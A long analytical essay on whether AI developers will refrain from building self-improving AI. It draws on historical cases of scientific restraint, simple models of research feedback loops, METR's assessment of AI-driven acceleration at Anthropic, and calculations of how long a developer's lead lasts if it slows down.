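Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. One way to do this is to pool data and reasoning before anyone decides, although this takes time and may spread dangerous information. Another is for each agent to ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In an example where true values vary as widely as the errors, each agent in a group of two should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each agent in a group of four only if its estimate is above 1. Agents who reason this way largely escape the curse, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* criticises people who assume that the curse applies to agents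 of every kind. An agent can also keep its own opinion but follow a law, a majority vote or its best guess at how the others would vote when deciding whether to act.

Much of this fits self-improving AI. A few developers can each act without the others' consent, the consequences may fall on everyone, and people inside the industry disagree about the danger. But developers also profit from acting, which the model leaves out. If each agent in the example above also expected a private gain worth half a unit, the chance that at least one of the five would go ahead would rise from 58% to 84%.

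Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the project has the same value whoever carries it out. But a developer may believe that it would handle a self-improving system more safely than a rival would. If two developers both believe this about themselves, they can agree completely about the danger and still both go ahead, so sharing their evidence would not stop them.

Profit weakens the other remedies too. A majority vote works because honest errors partly cancel out, but five companies that all stand to gain would err in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects. They also point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who gave up that ability out of caution. In AI, those would be the developers that had held back earliest. Deferring to national law is also limited, because the most permissive country can still let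 its developers go ahead.

Conformity has a mixed record, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with his access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse helped correct for this. Frontier AI hardly needs that correction, since investors are already paying companies to attempt AI self-improvement.

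### Fission research, 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently moved to New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a research team in Paris, that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if they decided anything. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on letters and interviews, weeks passed without a cable and the French assumed that Szilard's group had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

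German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep their results secret. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Szilard's, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

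Leading British physicists promised support, a team in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. In the first week of April, Joliot replied that the plan was very reasonable but too late, then added that his opinion was "to publish now". On 22 April, *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research into nuclear energy.

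Only the groups in Paris and New York were then doing the decisive experiment, so one refusal was enough to defeat the pact. By publishing, Joliot's team secured credit for its discovery and a better chance of funding for nuclear power, which Joliot expected to come long before any bomb. He also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. Any violation would have been visible at once, because it meant publishing, but nobody could have punished it. In a letter later that April, preserved in his correspondence with Szilard, Joliot accepted an agreement in principle but insisted that it cover every laboratory able to do the work.

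Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, simplifies the episode. It lists Fermi among the physicists behind the secrecy effort and reports that Joliot refused. But the pact was fragile in America too. According to Weart, Fermi had opposed secrecy from the start, and Columbia's administrators had not yet decided whether to support it when Joliot's answer arrived.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded. After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In the United States, Fermi and a colleague found in 1940 that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing the neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. A Columbia administrator persuaded Fermi to keep the result secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned instead to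 deuterium, a rare isotope of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit began asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement.

The war made these physicists fear helping Germany more than losing credit, so they withheld their papers but continued their research. Their secrecy helped one side build the bomb first. An AI developer that stops publishing its methods but keeps using them is practising the same kind of restraint.

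### Recombinant DNA, 1974

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with genes from a monkey virus when a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him about the danger to laboratory staff. If tumour genes from the virus got into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut, they might infect people. Berg postponed further experiments because he could not be certain his staff were safe.

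By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Berg gathered a small group of scientists in April 1974, and on 26 July the journal *Science* published their letter asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

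The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most participants concluded that the work should resume under strict rules. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that matched the precautions to the type of experiment. The precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing. For some experiments researchers also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

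Any laboratory with the technique could have broken the moratorium and gained a head start on important discoveries. But scientists earn credit by publishing, so a violator could not have gotten credit for the work without revealing the violation. The NIH paid for the vast majority of this research and could have withdrawn its money. The moratorium was also short, lasting about seven months from the letter to the conference, and it ended with permission to continue. The episode is good evidence that scientists will wait for rules, but weaker evidence that they will give up a valuable line of work.

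Berg himself doubted that others could repeat it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) explains that the scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before an entrenched opposition formed, whereas later disputes often involve economic self-interest and deep ethical conflict. Commercial interest existed in the 1970s too, as Yi (2025) describes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, but most of the research depended on public grants. The companies that would have to stop today depend on investors who expect a return.

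### Edited embryos, 2018

In 2003 China's health ministry issued regulations against editing the genes of human embryos, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. He had used CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA, to try to make the girls resistant to HIV. The girls could pass changes of this kind on to their own children.

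On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for illegally practising medicine, and he was free by April 2022. He and his collaborators had forged ethical review documents, according to Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison*. The court found they had acted "in seeking fame and wealth" and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to The Scientist's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail*. The court gave two colleagues lighter sentences and counted three edited babies in all, according to Kazinform's *Three jailed in China’s ‘gene-edited babies’ trial*.

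Many scientists could have done the same, since laboratories around the world use CRISPR. The forged documents helped hide the work until after the twins were born, but he wanted fame, so he had to announce what he had done, and the announcement exposed him. Restraint failed once, but the practice did not spread. Four years later, Grace could still describe heritable editing as something that countries barely pursue, even though they have no explicit agreement against it and it might make them more competitive.

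*New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the law in 70 countries reflects the view that heritable gene editing is too dangerous. If one scientist breaks such a ban, it still protects nearly everyone, because the direct harm is confined to a few children. But a ban on building a self-improving AI that nobody could control would have to hold every time, because a single violation might affect the whole world.

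The scientific case for the ban has begun to weaken. Hunt describes two new studies that edited early human embryos with a more precise method, which changes a single letter of DNA. A biologist who had thought embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier told her that the work had made it a possible treatment again. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) profiles Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Making babies from edited embryos is illegal in the United States, but the company's chief executive wants to persuade the public that the benefits outweigh the risks. When a ban depends on a method being unsafe, companies that would profit from ending the ban have a reason to argue that they have made the method safe.

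### Grace's case against inevitability

Grace argues that such restraint is common. She lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have stopped or slowed, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without opposition, people often don't pursue useful ideas. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people think.

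Grace also rejects the idea that restraint needs something close to a world government. People everywhere avoid eating sand, though no treaty forbids it, because hardly anyone would benefit. If advanced AI is likely to kill its makers along with everyone else, good information might be enough to make most of them stop. Habit, stigma and similar local laws can have the same effect, and she observes that countries with different cultures have often adopted similar precautions.

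Her examples disprove the claim that people always build whatever is possible and profitable as soon as they can. They do not show that every developer will abstain, because many of them show only delay, and some countries did build nuclear power stations. The comparison with sand works only if developers expect to be harmed themselves, and so far those that run a partial loop have mostly seen faster research and better products.

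A common reply to Grace is that AI research is more profitable than the technologies on her list and easier to hide. The point about profit is largely right. A vaccine maker earns nothing until a regulator approves the product, whereas a developer that uses AI to speed up its own research benefits immediately, without selling anything or asking for approval.

A large AI developer can hardly conceal that it exists, because a frontier training run takes thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and suppliers who know their customers. It can much more easily conceal what its models do inside the company. The public learned about the three unreleased models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration because the company had let METR examine its work. A developer that stopped requiring human approval for its agents' experiments would leave even less for outsiders to see. Unlike the biologists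 of 1974, it could also benefit from its results without publishing them.

The number of developers able to build a dangerous system may also grow. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's argument that suitable chips are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving, so if the leading developers refuse to build such a system, weaker ones will be able to build it later. She thinks even a delay of a year or two could be valuable, because safety researchers would have more time and politics and public opinion might change. But restraint becomes harder to sustain as more developers become able to build one. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of holding back on a single decision, the chance that all of them do is 77% with five developers and only 36% with twenty.

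## How much faster a self-improving programme would move

A developer that goes ahead while others hold back will overtake them only if its programme moves faster than theirs. The usual measure is a speed-up factor, the present rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. At a factor of 2, a developer makes two years of ordinary progress in one. People who expect an intelligence explosion think the factor will keep rising, because each improved model will speed up the work on the next.

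### The feedback loop in numbers

Better software lets a developer do more research with the same chips, but new ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. A number, r, describes the balance between these effects. Each time cumulative research effort on AI software doubles, the software's efficiency (the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute) doubles r times.

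Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and monthly research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. Doubling efficiency requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But the AI researchers are also twice as productive by then, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

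With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.59 times as much work as the previous one, but the researchers are twice as productive, so it takes 0.79 times as long. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long, so progress slows even though AI does all the work. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times the efficiency) |
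|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6.0, 8.1, 10.9 | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.0, 5.3, 4.8 | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 6.0, 4.8, 3.8 | 2.2 years |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times add up to no more than about 29 months, however many one includes. Efficiency could not become infinite in that time, as the sum literally implies, because every task needs some minimum amount of computing. The sum means only that progress would keep accelerating until the developer approached that minimum or met an obstacle that the model leaves out.

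The acceleration is hard to see at first. After one year, efficiency has doubled 2.3 times at r = 1.5 and 1.8 times at r = 0.7, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. After two years, the figures are 7.5 and 2.9 doublings. A government that waits for clear evidence of an explosion could therefore use up most of the time it has to act.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", which would need no additional chips. In a later paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimated its speed and size by adapting a growth model from economics in which research gets steadily harder. Besides r, the model's inputs are the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the distance between today's software and the best possible software, and the productivity lost when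 many researchers work in parallel. They thought it about 60% likely that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. Nobody can yet measure these inputs for AI that does all of its own research, so the percentages depend heavily on judgement.

With a large enough initial speed-up, a self-improving programme can overtake a careful one even without an explosion. If handing the research to AI immediately tripled the effort, the first doubling would take two months instead of six. At r = 1.5, the whole series of doublings would then take less than ten months. At r = 0.7, the programme would still slow down, but would complete its first four doublings in about 13 months, while a rival that kept to the old pace would need 24.

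### Chips, slow experiments and work that people still do

The simple model assumes that doubling AI researchers' productivity doubles the amount of research they do. In practice, they need chips to test their ideas, and if the developer's stock of chips is fixed, many ideas could be left waiting for a test. Agents that work in parallel also duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling productivity increases the research done by a factor of only 1.41, progress slows down at r = 1.5, the same value that gave an explosion in the simple model. Each doubling of efficiency still takes 1.59 times as much work as the last, so it now takes 1.12 times as long as the last one did.

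People who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a small model, the same chips can run twice as many trials, and the shortage eases as fast as the software improves. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, so developers must test those ideas at close to full size, which has kept growing. The dispute therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Frontier developers have years of private records on this question, while outsiders have very few.

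Real developers also keep buying chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that the total stock of compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3 times a year. A loop that would fade on a fixed stock of chips can keep going while the stock grows. More chips also help a developer that keeps AI out of its research, because more training compute improves models in fairly predictable ways. Such a developer might stay ahead of a rival with a moderately fast loop if it had many more chips.

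Training also takes calendar time. Suppose a developer needs twelve months to produce each new generation of models, including three for the large training run. Even if AI cut the other nine months to nothing, the developer could move at most four times as fast. More efficient methods can shorten the run, but only if the developer doesn't use the saved compute to train a larger model.

Work that people still do at their old pace has a similar effect, and it also weakens the feedback. Suppose AI does four fifths of the research sixteen times as fast as people could, while people do the rest. The research as a whole then goes four times as fast as it would with people alone. If the next model doubles the AI's speed, the research goes 4.4 times as fast, a gain of 11% rather than the simple model's 100%. If the developer then hands the last fifth to the AI too, the research goes 32 times as fast.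 A developer could therefore see modest gains for years, then a very large one when AI takes over the remaining work.

This calculation treats the mix of tasks as fixed, so it underestimates what a company can do. Managers can move staff to whatever is holding up the work. Researchers can also replace a scarce input with a plentiful one, for example by running ten small experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run.

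Tom Cunningham and eight other economists work through a series of such models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of them explain that they want to forecast whether AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, will start to grow faster. Using several models makes sense because a small change in an assumption about chips or staff can reverse the answer, as the examples above show, and the data do not settle which assumptions are right.

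All of these calculations assume that a developer works alone. But staff change jobs, companies publish some methods, and rivals copy what they can see. Improvements that spread this way could make the whole field accelerate even if no single company's loop would accelerate by itself. They would also speed up the careful developer, which would make it harder for an unrestrained rival to pull away.

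### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the actual speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

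Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR got most of the data it requested from Anthropic. The company shared test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained them, compute figures, staff numbers and its spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring acceleration met METR's team frequently.

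The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025 and found that it rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The forum commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic's models appear to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

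METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the measurement. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The team members still disagree, and they are less sure what the acceleration means for broader, less clearly defined work.

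The factor might be too high. The index favours tasks whose answers a program or another model can check, which are also the tasks on which AI training works best. A company could therefore double its pace on the index while improving much more slowly at messy work, such as deciding which research question to pursue. Anthropic's early growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, the factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

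METR also gives reasons why the factor may be too low. Some growth rates have recently risen further, and an average over the whole year hides a rise at its end. The index has also grown more slowly at times than the models' real-world effects. If Anthropic automates more of its research, the present factor will soon be out of date.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. According to thezvi, METR submitted about 100 pages. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations unsure how to combine it, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

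Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

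Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR depends on those companies' goodwill for any future study of this kind. Its result is more credible because it had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, given that research gets harder and progress depends on growing compute. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

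### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of that. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace.

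METR is confident that greater spending on compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. The company used more training compute each year, but it had also done so in the reference period, and the growth did not speed up. Because compute grew steadily, something else must have made progress speed up.

This answer covers the compute used to train models. Agents that write code and run experiments also need chips, as do the experiments. Part of the gain METR credits to AI may therefore depend on Anthropic's ability to pay for a very large number of agents. A rival with equally good models but far fewer chips would probably gain less from AI.

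Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of tasks that models can complete and the compute used to train them both historically grew by a factor of three to four a year. In 2024 and 2025, task length grew much faster, although spending on compute did not. The essay attributes this to new methods such as scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the graded results of its own attempts. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 and 2027 because a new method gives its largest gains early. By the same reasoning, some of Anthropic's recent acceleration could come from a human discovery whose effect will fade.

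METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research. If scores jump once in this way and then keep rising at the old rate, a straight line drawn through the later points may look steeper than the real trend.

dprkay redrew METR's graph to examine this possibility. The points also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This is one commenter's re-plot, made with Claude's help from very few models, and it still shows an acceleration after the jump. It lowers the factor without removing it. thezvi, who finds METR's result unsurprising, grants that someone who looked only at publicly available models could argue for a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change therefore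 depends on models that the public cannot test. Infobae reports that METR's factor is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's own report on a recent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer unreleased models.

Employees report far larger gains. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and because individual productivity differs from the pace of a whole company. For example, someone who finishes the code in an hour may still have to wait a week for the experiment.

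Counts of code have similar problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR research note, Kwa (2026) used the figure to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. He found that if each line is as good as before, coding agents alone more than double that output in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, since agents can easily produce longer code than a person would.

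Estimates are lower when surveys ask more careful questions. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI multiplied respondents' speed by 3, but the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Speed rose more than value because people use AI partly for work they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. On one version of the question about value, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR suspects that even these figures are too high.

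The self-reports and the index show the same direction of change, but the self-reports are poor evidence of its size. A factor of about 2 for Anthropic as a whole is plausible, and most of it probably comes from AI. The confidence interval makes the factor of 2 look more certain than it is, and the 80% figure rests largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### From a faster partial loop to a full one

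METR measured a partial loop, in which AI mainly assisted people. Its assessment is therefore good evidence that a developer can speed up substantially while people stay in charge, but only indirect evidence of how fast a programme would move without them.

A speed-up factor of 1.9 is also not enough to work out r. Better tools could double a laboratory's pace once without speeding it up further, but in a self-sustaining loop the factor would keep rising with each generation of models. METR would have to repeat the same measurement several times to detect this. The step from 1.7 to 1.9 is weak evidence of a rise, because it comes from adding a few recent models to the same graph. The index is also a scale of test scores, and there is no agreed way to convert its points into doublings of software efficiency.

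The strongest evidence for a further rise is that METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, and the compute for training and experiments, and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail, and it is not confident in the conclusion. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot tell which limits came closest to being bottlenecks.

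thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. Todd's projection has Claude leading most of the research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first. If choosing a direction, where OpenAI's agents still contribute least, remains slow human work, better agents will add less and less speed until someone automates that step too.

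Later measurements may not resolve this quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's evidence from publicly available models and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A test that the best models nearly always pass can't show how much better the next model is. Fast progress also doesn't necessarily mean immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, even though METR thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

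The argument about overtaking depends on how much faster a developer that uses AI in its research moves than one that doesn't. If every frontier developer speeds up equally, none gains on the others. On METR's central figures, Anthropic moves at 1.9 times the old pace, and would move at about 1.2 times without the recent contribution of AI. A rival that used AI as Anthropic does would therefore progress about 1.6 times as fast as a similar company that gave it up. If AI accounts for the same 80% of the speedup, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives a relative speed of 1.2 to 2.1. Giving up AI entirely could slow a company more than this, because engineers already had some help from it in the reference period. A full loop could widen the gap much further, but nobody has measured one.

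## How long a lead lasts when its holder slows down

If one developer stops using AI in its research and a rival continues, how soon the rival overtakes it depends on how far behind the rival starts and on what counts as overtaking. A developer can lead in capability, in market share, or in the power to decide how people use the technology, and it can lose one of these leads while keeping the others.

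### What it means to be overtaken

A rival overtakes the leader in capability when its best model, released or not, does better at the work that matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks of any claimed lead which capabilities it covers, how large it is and how long it will last. Which of two models leads can depend on the capability measured. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. Much of AI research is programming, so Anthropic may have been ahead in the skill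 that most helps a model improve its successors, even while OpenAI had the higher overall score.

Market share depends on a model's price and availability as well as its capability. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Meta released a model for repetitive work at $0.10 per million tokens of input text in the same November week that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on a widely used Artificial Analysis index. A cheap, weaker model can win customers from the best one, and a developer that keeps its best model private can lose customers to any rival. 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that a company that holds back also risks losing investors and researchers. Revenue and investment pay for chips, so a developer that loses market share can later fall behind in capability.

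A developer can also keep its capability but lose the power to decide who uses its models. According to Goldstein (2026), *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models.

The premise that rivals will overtake developers who hold back is mainly about capability, because a self-improving system can get ahead whether or not anyone buys it.

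### The gaps in 2026

The public gap between the leading American developers is a matter of weeks. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 was worth a little under two months. By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166. Epoch recalculates old scores when it adds tests and models, and Fable's score had moved by two points since Lee's comparison, so a two-point gap is within the range of ordinary revision.

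In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch's index (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 led with 65 at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, it tied with its rivals at 62 (Zvi, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi newsletter).

Epoch AI found that 17 models led its index between February 2024, when GPT-4 first lost the top spot, and June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no later model reached 100. But a company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because companies often replace their own leading model. OpenAI led for more than six months in a row, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for 98. Some of the changes in first place are also within the index's margin of error.

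Epoch AI measures the gap between countries on a given day as the time since the best American model was last at the level of the best Chinese model. From 2023 to early 2026 the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's average, because American companies often keep their best models private for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

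Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closer. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. The two figures can differ because the frontier rises in jumps, so a lead measured in months depends on the method. On cybersecurity tests the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because outside hosting services can make an open model perform worse.

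### Working out the time

A lead of L months shrinks at a rate equal to the difference between the two developers' paces. If a is the leader's pace and b is the rival's, both as multiples of the usual pace, the time until the rival catches up is

T = L ÷ (b − a).

If the leader is at least as fast as the rival, the rival never catches up. The table gives T in months for a rival at the usual pace and for one at 1.9 times that pace, the speed METR measured at Anthropic.

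| Lead | Usual-pace rival, leader stops | Usual-pace rival, leader at half pace | Fast rival, leader stops | Fast rival, leader at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 7 months | 7.0 | 14.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 12 months | 12.0 | 24.0 | 6.3 | 8.6 |

A leader that slows to half pace stays ahead of a rival moving at the usual pace for twice as long as a leader that stops. Against the fast rival, a leader that starts three months ahead stays in front only two weeks longer by slowing to half pace than by stopping. If the leader gives up only the recent contribution of AI to its research, and so moves at 1.2 times the usual pace, its three-month lead over the fast rival lasts 4.3 months.

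A temporary halt shortens a developer's lead by the length of the halt multiplied by the rival's pace. In an example from 80,000 Hours, if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. If a competitor's AI did all of its research, that competitor could gain several months from the same pause. Six weeks without any progress would shorten the lead by 1.5 months against a rival at the usual pace and by 2.9 months against the fast one.

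The formula assumes constant speeds, so it overestimates how long the lead lasts if the rival is accelerating. Suppose the rival starts at the usual pace, seven months behind, and doubles its speed every six months. A leader that stops then stays ahead for 5.1 months instead of 7. A leader at half pace stays ahead for 6.8 months instead of 14, so most of the extra time gained by slowing down instead of stopping disappears. The overestimate is larger for longer slowdowns, because the rival has more time to speed up.

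Plentiful compute, by contrast, helps a leader keep its lead. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. A developer that moved half of its compute from making models more capable to making them safer would therefore lose about three months of lead. This loss would happen only once, as long as its total compute kept growing as fast as its rival's, whereas a halt would shrink the lead further every month. The conversion from compute to months is based on past trends and might not hold if AI research starts to depend on how many agents a company can run.

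A single L also leaves out differences between kinds of progress, since a developer may be months ahead in mathematics but have no lead in programming. The formula should use the lead in AI research ability. Public indexes measure that lead only indirectly, and unreleased models may already have changed it.

### How a lead leaks

A rival's pace depends partly on the leader's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another and faces less wind. These developers can read what American researchers publish, hear about promising ideas from people who work on them, and adopt methods that others have already paid to test. They can also wait to buy training data and practice tasks. American companies pay high prices for these when they are new, and suppliers often sell them more widely and for far less some months later.

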